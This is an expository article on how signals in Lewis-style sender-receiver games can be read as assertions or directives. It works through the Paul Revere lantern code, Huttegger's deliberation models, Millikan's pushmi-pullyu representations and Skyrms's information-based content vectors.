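# Indicative and Imperative Content in Sender-Receiver Signaling Games

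## Signaling games and why their signals are ambiguous

A signaling game is a simple model of communication between two parties. The sender observes a state of the world and sends a signal. The receiver, who sees the signal but not the state, then acts. How much each gains depends on whether the act suits the state. The philosopher David Lewis introduced these games in his book *Convention* (1969) to explain how signals could get their meanings by convention. Biologists, economists and linguists work with similar models.

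One of Lewis's cases was the lantern code of April 1775. Philosophers use a version that Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, take from Longfellow's 1860 poem. The sexton of Boston's Old North Church finds out how the British will attack, and hangs one lantern in the belfry if they are coming by land and two if by sea. Paul Revere, who sees only the lanterns, prepares the defences to match. A single lantern could mean that the British are coming by land. It could equally be an instruction to prepare the land defences or, as Lepore and Stone allow, both. Indicative content is about how the world is, and a signal with only this content is an assertion. Imperative content is about what the receiver should do, and a signal with only this content is a directive.

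The historical Revere was on the sending side. In *A Letter from Col. Paul Revere to the Corresponding Secretary* (1798), he recalled agreeing with a Colonel Conant and others in Charlestown that two lanterns would show that the British "went out by Water" and one that they went by land. He then asked a friend in Boston to make the signals. The agreement as he reported it mentions two states and no acts, which makes the lanterns sound like assertions. But Conant and the others presumably knew what to do in each case, and the wording of a code then does little to settle whether its signals are assertions or instructions. Most signaling in nature does not rest on an agreement that anyone could look up.

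### The game and its equilibria

The smallest version of the game has two states, two signals and two acts. Each state occurs with probability one half, and exactly one act suits each state. The sender and receiver have the same interests, so they always receive the same payoff.

| | Revere prepares for land | Revere prepares for sea |
|---|---|---|
| British come by land | 1 | 0 |
| British come by sea | 0 | 1 |

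The lanterns do not appear in this table because whether the sexton hangs one or two affects the payoffs only through what Revere does on seeing them.

A sender's rule assigns a signal to each state, and a receiver's rule assigns an act to each signal. Each party has four possible rules. The sexton can use the familiar code, reverse it, always hang one lantern, or always hang two. Revere can read the lanterns by the familiar code, read them by the reverse code, always prepare for a land attack, or always prepare for a sea attack. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (Huttegger, 2007) gives the average payoffs for all sixteen combinations, which for the lanterns are as follows.

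| Sexton's rule | Revere reads familiar code | Revere reads reversed code | Revere always prepares for land | Revere always prepares for sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar code | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Reversed code | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always one lantern | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always two lanterns | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

A payoff of 1/2 is what Revere would get by guessing blindly. If the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere follows the familiar code, Revere prepares for a land attack every time and is right half the time.

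A Nash equilibrium is a pair of rules from which neither party can gain by changing alone. In a strict Nash equilibrium, a party who changes alone does worse. The table contains two strict equilibria, one where both use the familiar code and one where both use its reverse. Lewis used the term "signaling system" for an equilibrium like these, in which the act always fits the state. The payoffs favour neither signaling system, so Lewis could treat the meaning of the lanterns as a convention. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) still starts from this small game and builds up from its two signaling systems to signals with parts.

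Four more equilibria are not strict. In each, the sexton hangs the same number of lanterns whatever he has seen, and Revere prepares for the same attack whatever he sees in the belfry. These are called pooling equilibria because the sender uses the same signal for every state. They are poor outcomes, but neither man can do better by changing only his own strategy, since Revere can learn nothing from a signal that never changes, and varying the lanterns would not affect what Revere does.

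### Reaching a signaling system without reasoning

Lewis's players are rational, share an interest and know a good deal about each other. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, shows that much simpler processes lead to the same equilibria, so signaling systems don't need all of this. If they did, the obvious way to settle what a lantern means would be to find out what the sexton intended by it.

In evolutionary models no individual chooses a rule. Strategies that do better than average spread through reproduction or imitation. The usual equation is the replicator dynamics, dp(A)/dt = p(A) × [U(A) − U], where p(A) is the share of a population that follows strategy A, U(A) is the average payoff to A, and U is the average payoff in the whole population. With separate populations of senders and receivers, and without the rules that ignore the state or the signal, let x be the share of senders who use the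 familiar code and y the share of receivers who interpret signals by it. A sender with the familiar code succeeds with probability y, and a sender with the reversed code with probability 1 − y. The equation then becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1) for the senders and, similarly, dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2x − 1) for the receivers. So the familiar code spreads among senders when more than half the receivers use it, and among receivers when more than half the senders do. Both populations end with the familiar code if x + y starts above 1 and with the reversed code if it starts below 1. Populations that start with x + y exactly equal to 1 reach neither. Huttegger reports a similar result for a single population whose members take both roles, with the pooling rules included. Almost every starting point leads to a signaling system, provided that the two states are equally likely. With unequal odds, or with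 more than two states, signals and acts, some populations settle into mixtures of strategies that allow only partial communication or none.

Learning by trial and error can have the same effect within one pair of players, without either side representing the game or the other side. The Philosophers' Magazine explains the standard model with the lanterns. The sexton has one urn for land and one for sea, and each starts with a one-lantern ball and a two-lantern ball. The colonists have an urn for each number of lanterns, and each starts with a land ball and a sea ball. When the sexton sees how the British are coming, he draws a ball at random from the matching urn and hangs the number of lanterns it shows. The colonists then draw from the urn that matches the lanterns and prepare for the attack shown on their ball. Both sides put their balls back, and if the colonists prepared for the right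 attack, each side adds another ball of the same kind. A first success therefore raises the chance of the same draw from the same urn from one half to two thirds. Later successes make each side's draws more consistent, which makes them easier for the other side to learn from. *Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) proves that with two states, two signals and two acts, this scheme reaches optimal coordination in the long run, even though the game has other equilibria.

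Planer and Godfrey-Smith, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, group evolution and reinforcement learning with imitation and rational choice. In each, the sender's rule persists because of what the receiver does, and the receiver's rule because of what the sender does, so all four can keep a signaling system in place. One individual can fill both roles. In an example from *Convention for One* (2026), Kate wakes at night, takes a pill, and tips over the medicine bottle so that she will know later that she has taken it. Earlier Kate is the sender and later Kate is the receiver. The tipped bottle is ambiguous in the same way as the lantern, since a note reading "pill taken" and one reading "take no pill" would serve her equally well in its place.

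### One signal, one state, one act

In a signaling system, one lantern hangs if and only if the British come by land, and Revere prepares for a land attack if and only if one lantern hangs. Anyone who knows these two rules can infer both the state and the act from the lantern with certainty. If one translator rendered the lantern as "the British are coming by land" and another as "prepare for a land attack", they would still agree about when it appears and what follows. The payoffs give no reason to prefer either translation, because they depend on which act is paired with which state, and the lantern only links the two. Huttegger concludes that simple signaling games lack the structure to make the distinction between indicative and imperative signals more than an interpretation. Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, describes the meanings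 that evolve in these games as hybrids between assertions and directives, and notes that Lewis had already seen the difficulty.

Information theory puts a number on the tie. The mutual information between two variables is the average number of bits by which knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. For states and signals the formula is

I(state; signal) = Σ p(state, signal) × log₂ [ p(state, signal) / (p(state) × p(signal)) ],

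where the sum runs over every combination of a state and a signal. Under the familiar code only two combinations ever occur, land with one lantern and sea with two, and each has probability ½. Each state by itself has probability ½, and so has each signal. Each combination therefore contributes ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½, and the total is 1 bit. Put acts in place of states and every number stays the same, so the lanterns also carry 1 bit about what Revere will do. At a pooling equilibrium both figures are 0.

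Skyrms distinguishes these two kinds of information, about the state and about the act, and points out that both are also at their maximum when the players miscoordinate completely. If the sexton uses the familiar code and Revere reads it backwards, the lanterns still carry 1 bit about the state and 1 bit about the act, but Revere prepares for the wrong attack every time. So besides carrying information, a signaling system must match the act to the state.

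The two figures can differ when the pairing is imperfect. Suppose the sexton carelessly hangs the wrong number of lanterns a quarter of the time, while Revere still follows the familiar code. The lanterns now carry only about 0.19 bits about the state but still a full bit about the act. Few people would say that the sexton's carelessness had turned a report into an order, so a difference between the two figures is not enough to make a signal a directive without some account of where the difference comes from.

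### Two names for the double reading

The philosopher William Harms treats the double reading as a distinct kind of meaning. As Huttegger presents his view, a signal has primitive content if it both tracks the environment and motivates behaviour. Tracking determines when the signal is true, and motivating determines the proper response to it. The signal therefore refers to a state together with an act. Human sentences usually either track or motivate, but not both. On a common view in the philosophy of language, indicative and imperative sentences both start from a proposition, a unit of content that can be true or false. An indicative presents the proposition as fact, and an imperative uses it to command. Harms's account needs no propositions, so it can cover warning cries that have no good translation into a human language.

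Ruth Millikan had reached a similar idea from the theory of biological functions. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), she calls representations that describe a state and direct an act at once "pushmi-pullyu", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Her first example is the call a hen makes when she has found food. The call is directive, something like "come here now and eat!", because its function is to bring the chicks to the food so that they eat. It is also descriptive, something like "here's food now", because it can serve this function only if there is food where the hen calls.

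Millikan argues that such a call is more primitive than a description and a directive joined together. An animal has to combine a pure description with a goal, or a pure directive with facts, before it can act, and both require a capacity for practical inference. The chicks, on her assumption, need no such capacity, because hearing the call leads straight to running over. This claim is about what goes on inside the receiver, which the game does not specify. A chick might run by reflex, while Revere might look at the belfry, form a belief, recall that he wants to stop the British and only then give his orders. Both can follow receiver's rules of the same form, but on Millikan's account only the chick clearly has a pushmi-pullyu representation.

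Philosophers disagree about whether all representations are pushmi-pullyu representations. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if simple representations are, then all representations must be, given the core claims of teleosemantics, the family of theories (including Millikan's) that derive the content of representations from their biological functions. A weather report would then have both sorts of content, as the hen's call does, though the two would differ in complexity. If Artiga is right, a teleosemanticist who wants to tell assertions from directives needs a further criterion, just as someone who starts from the bare game does.

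### Where the proposed criteria look

Lewis distinguished indicative from imperative signals by which party has to deliberate, and Huttegger built a game around that idea. Skyrms's later account of content compares how a signal changes the probabilities of the states with how it changes those of the acts. Zollman gave the sender two receivers who must act differently, which shows whether the state or the act stays the same whichever receiver gets a given signal. In another approach, one party observes the state and the other holds the goal, each privately. Theories of functional content appeal to the states or acts whose involvement explains why sender and receiver keep using the signal as they do. Direction of fit, an older idea from outside game theory, concerns whether a representation should match the world or vice versa. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, splits the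 signal into two components, one about the state and one that marks whether the receiver can act on the first alone or must also consider something only the receiver can see.

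## Who has to deliberate

Lewis thought some signals were less ambiguous than the lanterns. He called indicative signals "signals-that" and imperative ones "signals-to", and allowed for neutral signals, which fit both descriptions. He told them apart by how much the sender and receiver each have to decide. In *Convention*, he calls the rules they follow contingency plans. A plan may prescribe a particular act or leave the choice of act to whoever follows it.

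In *Language Barriers*, Blume and Board (2009) express Lewis's criterion in terms of this discretion. A signal is indicative if the receiver has discretion and imperative if the sender does. In the lantern example, neither has discretion because the plans fix the signal for each state and the act for each signal, so the signals can be read as either indicative or imperative.

Staudacher (2010), in *Use theories of meaning between conventions and social norms*, quotes Lewis's example of the flags that ships hoist. The sender's plan matches particular flags to particular predicaments. Officers on nearby ships are to "act as would be appropriate" if the signaling ship is in that predicament, and they have to judge for themselves whether to send a boat or keep away, so the flags are assertions by the discretion criterion. Lewis also discusses riders who steer their horses by shouting "gee!" and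 "haw!", although he uses them to make a different point. The rider decides when to turn, and a trained horse turns one way at "gee!" and the other at "haw!", so the shouts are directives.

Whether a signal is read as indicative or imperative affects what counts as a failure. In Staudacher's example, Suske hears the weather forecast and shows Wiske a red card if the next day will be sunny and a green one if it will rain. Wiske wears sunglasses after a red card and takes a raincoat after a green one. Lewis marks the reading with a code number, 0 for indicative and 1 for imperative. If Suske shows the red card before a rainy day, the card is false under 0 whatever Wiske does, but under 1 Wiske satisfies it by wearing sunglasses in the rain.

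### From discretion to deliberation

Blume and Board state Lewis's criterion in terms of discretion, but other accounts state it in terms of deliberation. As Staudacher presents it, a receiver who deliberates before acting is evidence that the signal is indicative, and one who just reacts is evidence that it is imperative. In *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, Huttegger applies the test to both sender and receiver. A signal is indicative if only the receiver has to deliberate, and imperative if the sender has to deliberate and the receiver must not. For instance, a doctor usually tells patients what to do because they could not work it out from the diagnosis. But if someone has information that would help you make your own decision, you want the information, not an instruction.

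Huttegger uses "deliberation" to mean any mechanism that processes information and eventually produces an output, such as a decision, so even a cell could deliberate. The important question is which party acquires and processes the information.

Deliberation differs from discretion because it depends on what goes on inside whoever follows the plan, not on what the plan leaves open. A soldier may need a minute to work out what a coded order requires even though only one response is permitted, and a ship's officer who is free to choose may act out of habit. Deliberation in Huttegger's sense also includes working out what the state is. A squirrel that takes time to decide whether it has really seen a predator is deliberating, and this counts towards calling its alarm an imperative. It would not count on the discretion reading, because the squirrel is only trying to get the facts right.

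### A game in which players choose whether to deliberate

Huttegger builds the criterion into a signaling game by combining two coordination problems. The receiver's act has to fit the state, as before, and exactly one player has to deliberate. Which player should deliberate depends on the state.

A small change to the lantern story illustrates this. Suppose a land attack comes so fast that the sexton must work out the right response himself and Revere must carry it out at once. A sea attack takes longer, so the sexton should signal as soon as he sees the boats and let Revere work out the response. Both men receive the following payoffs.

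| | Revere deliberates, prepares for land | Revere prepares for land at once | Revere deliberates, prepares for sea | Revere prepares for sea at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land attack, sexton deliberates | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Land attack, sexton does not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sea attack, sexton deliberates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sea attack, sexton does not | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In each of the two states, the sexton chooses whether to deliberate and which of two signals to send, so he has four options per state and 4 × 4 = 16 strategies. Revere also has 16, because for each signal he chooses whether to deliberate and which act to perform. He cannot see whether the sexton has deliberated, so he has to rely on the lanterns to know both what to prepare for and whether to deliberate first.

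If the two attacks are equally likely, the game has 54 pure equilibria, in which neither player randomises. Only two are strict, (s10, r10) and (s11, r7), where s1 to s16 are Huttegger's labels for the sender's strategies and r1 to r16 for the receiver's. At (s11, r7), the sexton deliberates before hanging one lantern for a land attack, but hangs two for a sea attack without deliberating. Revere prepares for land without deliberating when he sees one lantern, but deliberates before preparing for sea when he sees two. By the deliberation criterion, one lantern is imperative and two are indicative. At (s10, r10), the players do the same with the lanterns swapped. Both equilibria yield the full payoff of 1.

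The other 52 equilibria are worse. In 36 of them, the players succeed in only one of the two states, so their average payoff is ½. In the remaining 16, their payoff is always zero. The sexton deliberates only about sea attacks, which is the wrong way round, and Revere either prepares for land after deliberating or prepares for sea at once, neither of which ever succeeds. These 16 are still equilibria because neither man can raise the payoff by changing only his own strategy.

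Huttegger simulated the game with populations of senders and receivers under the replicator dynamics. Every run ended at one of the two strict equilibria, about half at each. He then proved more generally that if the two states are equally likely, and for each state exactly one assignment of who deliberates is best, almost every starting mix that includes all the strategies evolves to a strict equilibrium. In the lantern game, the strict equilibria are (s10, r10) and (s11, r7). They attract equal shares of the starting points because they differ only in that the two signals are swapped.

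The proof relies on the fact that both players always receive the same payoff. Let xᵢ be the share of senders who use strategy i and uᵢ their average payoff, let yⱼ and vⱼ be the same for receivers, and let u be the average payoff overall. Under the replicator dynamics,

du/dt = Σ xᵢ(uᵢ − u)² + Σ yⱼ(vⱼ − u)².

Every term is a share multiplied by a square, so the average payoff never falls. It keeps rising until all the strategies still in use earn the same. Huttegger shows that the strict equilibria are the only stable resting points, and that a population has zero probability of starting at a point from which it would settle anywhere else.

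### When the wrong player deliberates

Huttegger acknowledges that the payoffs in this first model are harsh. In a second model, he lets the players earn something when the wrong one deliberates. If the sexton fails to deliberate about a land attack but Revere deliberates and prepares for land, they earn ½. They also earn ½ if the sexton deliberates about a sea attack and Revere prepares for sea without deliberating. If both deliberate or neither does, they still earn nothing.

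The second model has 28 pure equilibria. Huttegger counts six as strict, but his payoffs give eight. Each attack has two possible deliberators, so there are four ways to divide the work. Each division forms one strict equilibrium with the familiar code and another with the reversed code.

| Who deliberates about land | Who deliberates about sea | Average payoff | Signal for land | Signal for sea | Strategy pairs | Share of runs reaching each pair |
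|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexton | Revere | 1 | Imperative | Indicative | (s10, r10), (s11, r7) | About 40% |
| Sexton | Sexton | ¾ | Imperative | Imperative | (s14, r2), (s15, r3) | About 5% |
| Revere | Revere | ¾ | Indicative | Indicative | (s2, r14), (s3, r15) | About 5% |
| Revere | Sexton | ½ | Indicative | Imperative | (s6, r6), (s7, r11) | Not reported |

Huttegger's list omits the bottom row, where the wrong man deliberates about each attack. These pairs are strict because a player who tries to correct the mistake alone makes things worse. If the sexton starts to deliberate about land attacks while Revere still does so too, their payoff in that state falls from ½ to 0. The reported percentages leave almost no runs for the two missing pairs, so few starting points can lead to them. By Huttegger's own result that strict equilibria are stable, though, a population that did reach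 one would tend to stay there. (The preprint of *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* sometimes gives (s11, r7) as (s11, r10) or (s11, r3) in this model. These are slips, since neither pair is an equilibrium.)

In all eight strict equilibria the lanterns form a signaling system, but who deliberates, and therefore how each signal is read, changes from row to row. The deliberation criterion can therefore distinguish signals that are identical in the simple game. Huttegger accepts that this distinction becomes less important if the payoff of ½ rises to 1, which makes all eight equilibria equally good. If the payoffs don't depend on whether anyone deliberates, the game is the simple one again and the distinction has no meaning in it.

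### Objections to the criterion

Both models assume payoffs that depend on who deliberates, and the theorems show that populations will then usually divide up the deliberating well. Deliberation has no other role in the game. The sexton knows the state from the start and learns nothing more by thinking about it. If he and Revere were instead each choosing whether to wear a hat, the same table would produce the same 54 equilibria, but nobody would call a signal imperative because only its sender wore a hat. Huttegger justifies the payoffs by pointing to the drawbacks of deliberation in real cases. It takes time, for instance, and it may be useless to someone who lacks the necessary information. He adds that more advanced models should make such effects explicit. Until they do, the reasons for calling one signal imperative and another indicative come from facts about the situation that the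 modeller has put into the payoffs, and the game shows only that signals of both kinds can evolve.

The first model is also stricter than Lewis's criterion. Under that criterion, the sender of an indicative does not have to deliberate, but in the model a sexton who deliberates anyway in a sea attack loses the whole payoff. This is a problem for one of Huttegger's own applications. Huttegger suggests that science produces indicatives because it informs people about the world, whereas systems of norms mostly produce imperatives because their function is to regulate behaviour. Yet scientists process a great deal of information before they report a result, and their readers may then think hard about what to do with it. In the first model, two players who behaved like this would earn nothing. Discretion fits this case better, because the results largely settle what an honest scientist can report,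 while readers can respond in many ways.

A cry of "Help!" raises the opposite problem. It sounds like an imperative, but people who hear it often have to work out what to do. Huttegger replies first that the right response is sometimes obvious, and second that when it is not, the required response is to start deliberating, which the hearer does without first deliberating about whether to. The second reply is too broad. Revere also starts deliberating when he sees two lanterns at (s11, r7), without first deliberating about whether to. If that is enough to make "Help!" an imperative, two lanterns should be one too, and the model has no indicatives left.

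Linguists object to the criterion more generally. Chen reports that Franke finds it methodologically odd because field linguists classify sentences as imperatives without investigating whether the speaker or listener has deliberated. Franke wants formal models to use the criteria linguists use to distinguish types of clause across languages, and has built such models himself. The objection is strong for human language, since "Mind the step!" is an imperative even when someone shouts it without thinking.

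Chen replies on Huttegger's behalf that the model is also meant to cover animal signals, to which this objection does not straightforwardly apply. Animals have no clause types for a linguist to compare. Huttegger's account requires only that each party have some mechanism for processing information, not that it have beliefs or desires, so he does not have to define an imperative as a signal from someone who wants someone else to do something.

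Lewis's criterion does seem to fit some animal signals. Huttegger cites Boesch's observations of Brutus, the alpha male of a chimpanzee group in the Taï forest. When Brutus drummed on two trees in succession, the group set off in the direction from the first to the second. When he drummed twice on the same tree, they rested for about an hour. Huttegger finds it hard not to interpret the drumming as imperative, because an indicative translation would be complicated. It is also imperative by Lewis's criterion if Brutus chose the route and the others simply followed, but an observer would need evidence of this.

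However, the reply does not address Huttegger's aim of bringing signaling games closer to human languages. He concedes that a sceptic might be right to reject an account of meaning that leaves out a distinction as basic as the one between indicatives and imperatives. Chen describes English pairs such as "The door is closed" and "Close the door" as having common content. Both are about the door being closed, but the first reports it and the second tells someone to bring it about. At Huttegger's best equilibria, the imperative and the indicative have nothing in common, because they go with different states and different acts. In the second model, the signal for a land attack is imperative at some equilibria and indicative at others, but no single equilibrium has both versions.

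Zollman objects that the signals carry too much information. As Chen presents his view, an indicative should carry perfect information about the state but not about the act, and an imperative should carry perfect information about the act but not about the state. At (s10, r10) and (s11, r7), the lanterns carry 1 bit about the state and 1 bit about the act, as in the simple game. Revere may deliberate after seeing two lanterns, but he always prepares for sea, so anyone who knows his strategy can predict the act from the signal.

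This objection counts against deliberation more than against discretion. Suppose that after seeing two lanterns, Revere can defend either of two landing places and chooses using his own local knowledge. If he defends each place half the time, two lanterns still identify the state, but they leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the act. Staudacher makes a similar point about ordinary speech. On hearing that it is raining, one person stays at home and another takes a raincoat, and neither reaction is the conventional one. Huttegger's deliberating receiver has no such choice, because only one act is right in each state.

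## How much a signal says about states and about acts

Zollman's objection to Huttegger's model was about how much information the lanterns carry about the state and how much they carry about the act. Comparing the two amounts could itself be a way to distinguish indicative from imperative signals, without determining who deliberates. Skyrms developed the measures needed to make this comparison.

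### Skyrms's content vectors

For Skyrms, a signal carries information if it changes probabilities. To find out what it carries about the states, take each state in turn, divide its probability given the signal by its prior probability, and take the base-2 logarithm of the result. The list of these numbers, one for each state, is the signal's informational content:

⟨ log₂ [p(state 1 | signal) / p(state 1)], log₂ [p(state 2 | signal) / p(state 2)], … ⟩

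An entry is positive if the signal makes that state more likely, negative if it makes the state less likely, and zero if it does not change the state's probability.

*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) gives the example of four equally likely states and a signal that rules out all but the second. The probability of the second state rises from ¼ to 1, a ratio of 4, so its entry in the vector is log₂ 4 = 2. The other three probabilities fall to 0, so their ratios are 0. Zero has no logarithm, but the logarithm falls without limit as the ratio approaches 0, so Skyrms writes −∞. The vector is ⟨−∞, 2, −∞, −∞⟩.

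Most signals are less decisive. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, imagines monkey alarm calls in a world with four states: a nearby eagle, a leopard, a snake, or none of these. He gives the last two vectors in the table below without prior probabilities. They correspond to the probabilities shown if the four states are equally likely beforehand.

| Probabilities after the signal | Vector for states | States still possible | Amount of information |
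|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | ⟨−∞, 2, −∞, −∞⟩ | Leopard | 2 bits |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 | ⟨1.26, 0.68, −∞, −∞⟩ | Eagle or leopard | 1.03 bits |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | ⟨1.0, 0.26, −1.32, −1.32⟩ | All four | 0.31 bits |

The amount in the last column, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of the entries, weighted by the probabilities after the signal. Isaac (2017) points out in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information* that averaging loses the particular content, since the amount does not show which states became more likely. Averaging this amount over all the signals, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the mutual information between states and signals.

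Skyrms treats acts the same way. The entry for an act is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability given the signal to its prior probability. When the sexton and Revere both follow the familiar code, one lantern has the vector ⟨1, −∞⟩ for the states (land, sea) and the same vector for the acts (prepare for land, prepare for sea). If Revere reads the code backwards, the vector for acts becomes ⟨−∞, 1⟩. The vector for states does not change, because it depends only on the prior probabilities of the states and the sexton's rule.

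Shea and colleagues don't use logarithms. They take the probabilities after the signal as its content, so the first call in the table has the content ⟨0, 1, 0, 0⟩. This is easier to read, but a signal that changes nothing also has such a list, so they have to add a rule that such a signal has no content. Isaac prefers Skyrms's version, partly because of work by Bullinaria and Levy, who built similar vectors for words from how often other words occur nearby and tested them on tasks such as synonym questions from an English exam. The vectors that did best were like Skyrms's but had zeros in place of all the negative entries. Vectors that kept the negative entries did worst. This only partially supports Skyrms, whose vectors need negative entries to show what a signal rules out.

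### Propositions as a special case

Philosophers often think of a proposition as a set of possible situations, those in which it is true. Skyrms obtains propositions from his vectors by looking for entries of −∞. If a signal rules out at least one state, its propositional content is that one of the remaining states obtains. The second call in the table therefore has the content "eagle or leopard". The third rules nothing out, so it has informational content but no propositional content. This is why Skyrms (2010), in *The flow of information in signaling games*, presents informational content as a generalisation of propositional content. (Birch objects that a proposition of this kind can never be false, because the signal never occurs in a state that it rules out.)

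The same procedure works for acts. One lantern rules out Revere preparing for a sea attack, leaving only the prediction that he will prepare for a land attack. A British spy who knew the code could make the same prediction on seeing the lantern, without being given an order. An order also differs from a prediction in that it is disobeyed, not made false, if the receiver does something else. So even a signal that carries complete information about an act is not obviously a directive.

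In *Propositional content in signals*, Skyrms and Barrett (2019) accept that the same signal often carries information about both states and acts, but they reserve the term "propositional meaning" for meaning about states. They also distinguish a signal's content from the information it carries, which Skyrms's original account did not do.

### Does comparing the two amounts give a criterion?

Carrying more information about acts than about states might be good evidence that a signal is a directive, even if carrying information about acts is not enough to make it one. Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, propose a criterion of this kind, the Informational Asymmetry Principle. They treat pleasant and unpleasant mental states as signals between a sender and a receiver. A mental state that carries more information about the world than about behaviour has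 only indicative content. One that carries more about behaviour has only imperative content, and one that carries equal amounts is a pushmi-pullyu state. They measure information using mutual information or something like it.

For instance, seeing a tree gives you a lot of information about the tree but little about what you will do next. A motor command to move a hand carries a lot of information about the movement but little about the state of the world. Martínez and Barlassina credit the principle to Zollman and to Martínez and Klein's *Pain signals are predominantly imperative* (2016). They regard it as a heuristic that gives defeasible evidence, so a few wrong verdicts would not refute it. But a new calculation from the definitions shows that the principle can go wrong systematically in simple signaling games.

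The calculation uses entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable in bits. For a variable X, the formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely states have an entropy of 2 bits. Let S be the state, M the signal and A the act. Then

I(S; M) = H(M) − H(M | S) and I(M; A) = H(A) − H(A | M),

where H(M | S) is the uncertainty about the signal that remains for someone who knows the state, and H(A | M) is the uncertainty about the act that remains for someone who knows the signal.

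Suppose both players follow deterministic rules and the receiver sees only the signal. The state then determines the signal, so H(M | S) = 0 and the information about states equals H(M). The signal determines the act, so H(A | M) = 0 and the information about acts equals H(A). Each signal leads to only one act, though several signals may lead to the same act, so H(A) is never larger than H(M). A signal in such a game therefore never carries more bits about acts than about states, and it never counts as imperative under the principle.

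Arguably, the comparison should allow for the initial uncertainty, since no signal can carry more than 1 bit about two acts. Dividing the information about states by H(S) and the information about acts by H(A) gives the share of each uncertainty that the signal removes. The share for states is H(M)/H(S), which is at most 1. The share for acts is H(A)/H(A), which is always 1 if the receiver uses more than one act. The signals can then never count as indicative, because the share for states never exceeds the share for acts.

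Suppose the British could come by a north road or a south road, or land at an east beach or a west beach, each with probability ¼. Revere can only block both roads or guard both beaches. The sexton could use two, three or four different signals:

| Sexton's code | Bits about states | Bits about acts | Share for states | Share for acts | Verdict by bits | Verdict by shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
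| One signal for the roads, one for the beaches | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | Both | Imperative |
| One for each road, one for the beaches | 1.5 | 1 | ¾ | 1 | Indicative | Imperative |
| One for each road and each beach | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Indicative | Both |

In each state, Revere does the same thing under all three codes, and both men receive the same payoffs. Yet each row has a different pair of verdicts, and the two verdicts in the middle row contradict each other.

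Shares also depend on how finely the modeller divides the states. With the code in the top row, if the modeller distinguishes only land from sea, H(S) is 1 bit and the share for states is 1. The signals then count as both indicative and imperative instead of only imperative, although neither man has changed what he does. Raw bits don't have this problem here, because with deterministic rules H(M) depends only on how often the sexton uses each signal.

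Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, describes a teamwork game in which each receiver's situation matches the top row. The sender observes one of four equally likely states and sends one of two signals to each of two receivers, who each choose between two acts. Every state requires a different pair of acts. In a signaling system, each receiver's signal leaves two states open but determines that receiver's act, so the signal would count as imperative by shares. Skyrms says that the sender can be thought of as conveying information about either the situation or the best act, and that the two are equivalent in games this simple.

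### Where an asymmetry can come from

The results change if the rules are not deterministic or if the players use other information. A signal can't carry more information about the act than its own entropy, H(M). So if it carries more bits about the act than about the state, H(M | S) must be above zero, meaning the sender's choice of signal depends partly on chance or on something the modeller has not counted as part of the state. Similarly, shares can favour the indicative reading only if H(A | M) is above zero, that is, if the receiver does not always respond to the same signal with the same act.

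Carelessness alone can make the signals imperative or indicative. If the sexton hangs the wrong number of lanterns a quarter of the time, the signals carry less information about the state than about the act, so both comparisons classify them as imperative. If the sexton is reliable but Revere misreads the lanterns a quarter of the time, the signals carry more information about the state than about the act and become indicative. The same would happen if Revere understood the signals but disobeyed them a quarter of the time. This implies that soldiers could turn their officers' orders into reports by disobeying them, which would be odd.

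Martínez and Barlassina have better reasons for the asymmetries in their own examples. A motor command depends on information about the world and on other information, including the person's goals, so it can vary when the world does not. What someone does after seeing a tree also depends on much besides the tree. They add that the relevant uncertainty is that of the mechanism that uses the signal, and this mechanism may already have some information. So the principle is more plausible when the sender or receiver uses further information than when one of them makes mistakes. But the amounts of information a signal carries about states and acts don't distinguish these cases on their own, so someone who applies the principle has to know why the signal carries less information about one than the other.

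### Carrying information without making a difference

Skyrms's measure of information about acts also has a problem. A signal can carry this information without influencing what anyone does. Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville show this in *Signals that make a Difference* with a simple organism. One part of the organism detects an environmental cue, which is on or off with equal probability. It sends an "on" or "off" signal to another part, which acts when the signal is on. As a by-product, the sender also produces an identical signal on a second channel, which does not reach the receiver or anything else.

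The duplicate signal still carries 1 bit about the act, as much as the working signal. Someone who knows either signal learns nothing more about the act from the other, so this comparison can't show which channel is idle. Mutual information alone can't show it either, because it is symmetric and so is the same whether a signal causes an act, an act causes a signal, or both have a common cause.

To tell the channels apart, Calcott and colleagues consider what would happen if someone interfered with them. A choirboy who removed a lantern from the belfry could have changed what Revere did. If the sexton had put a second set of lanterns where no one could see them, removing one of those would have changed nothing. They turn this idea into a measure called average control:

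Σ p(w) × Σ p(m) × Σ p(a | do(m), do(w)) × log₂ [ p(a | do(m), do(w)) / p(a | do(w)) ],

where w is a state, m a signal and a an act, and the three sums run over all states, signals and acts. The notation do(m) means that an experimenter sets the signal to m instead of waiting for the sender to produce it. In effect, the experimenter puts the organism in one state and sets the signal to each of its values as often as it normally occurs across all states. The mutual information between these settings and the resulting acts shows how much control the signal has in that state. The experimenter then repeats this in the other states and takes the average, weighted by how likely each state is.

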